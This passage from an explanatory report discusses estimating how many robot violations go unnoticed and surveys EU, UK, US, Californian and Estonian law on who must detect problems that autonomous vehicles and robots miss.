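A robot company could use the same method to estimate its own *d*. Suppose its auditors find 40 violations and the public reports 10, of which 4 are also among the 40. The estimated total is 40 × 10 / 4 = 100. By that estimate, the auditors notice about 40 per cent of all violations, the public notices about 10 per cent, and neither group notices 54 of the 100. The estimate would again be too low if both groups tended to notice the same conspicuous violations, but it would still be far better than treating the 46 known cases as the total. The method requires only two groups that look separately and a person who compares their lists.

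### Who has to notice under current law

As of late 2026, much of the relevant European and British law has been enacted but does not yet apply. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and override or stop it. The article treats noticing as a human job but sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

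Those duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 largely does not apply to cars, because the Act leaves them to the rules on vehicle approval, and an ordinary vacuum robot is unlikely to count as high-risk.

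The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots that move. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine will need a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movements and working area, and alerts them to unforeseen or dangerous situations. The view could reveal something the machine has missed, but an alert from the machine's own software, like help on request, depends on the machine noticing the problem. Most household appliances fall under other rules.

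Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to settling who must notice what the robot does not. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, which is close to what this report means by full autonomy. When such a vehicle has nobody on board who could take charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act also requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles. The government aims to have the main scheme in force in the second half of 2027 and is starting with permits for pilot passenger services.

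In the United States, no federal standard covers remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications and for transmission delays, and require companies to report more. Better-qualified staff and faster connections would improve the answers to requests for help. The reporting rules matter more for violations the vehicle does not notice, particularly if they cover trips on which nobody asked for help.

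Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to a driverless car's manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Police previously wrote traffic tickets to drivers, so when officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. The notice is not a fine, but the company and the regulator can learn from it about a violation that the car may never have detected, provided that an officer learns of the violation first.

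Estonia's rules for delivery robots were already in force when the robot and the bus collided in Tallinn. Besides the duty to report injuries that the operator can recognise, the operator or user must make sure after an accident that the robot stops and poses no further danger, according to Pashkevich. ERR News quotes Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau as saying that a passenger who fell can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident. The insurer then establishes who was at fault and may recover the money from the robot's owner. If a passenger makes a claim, an outside company therefore has a financial reason to find out what the robot did.
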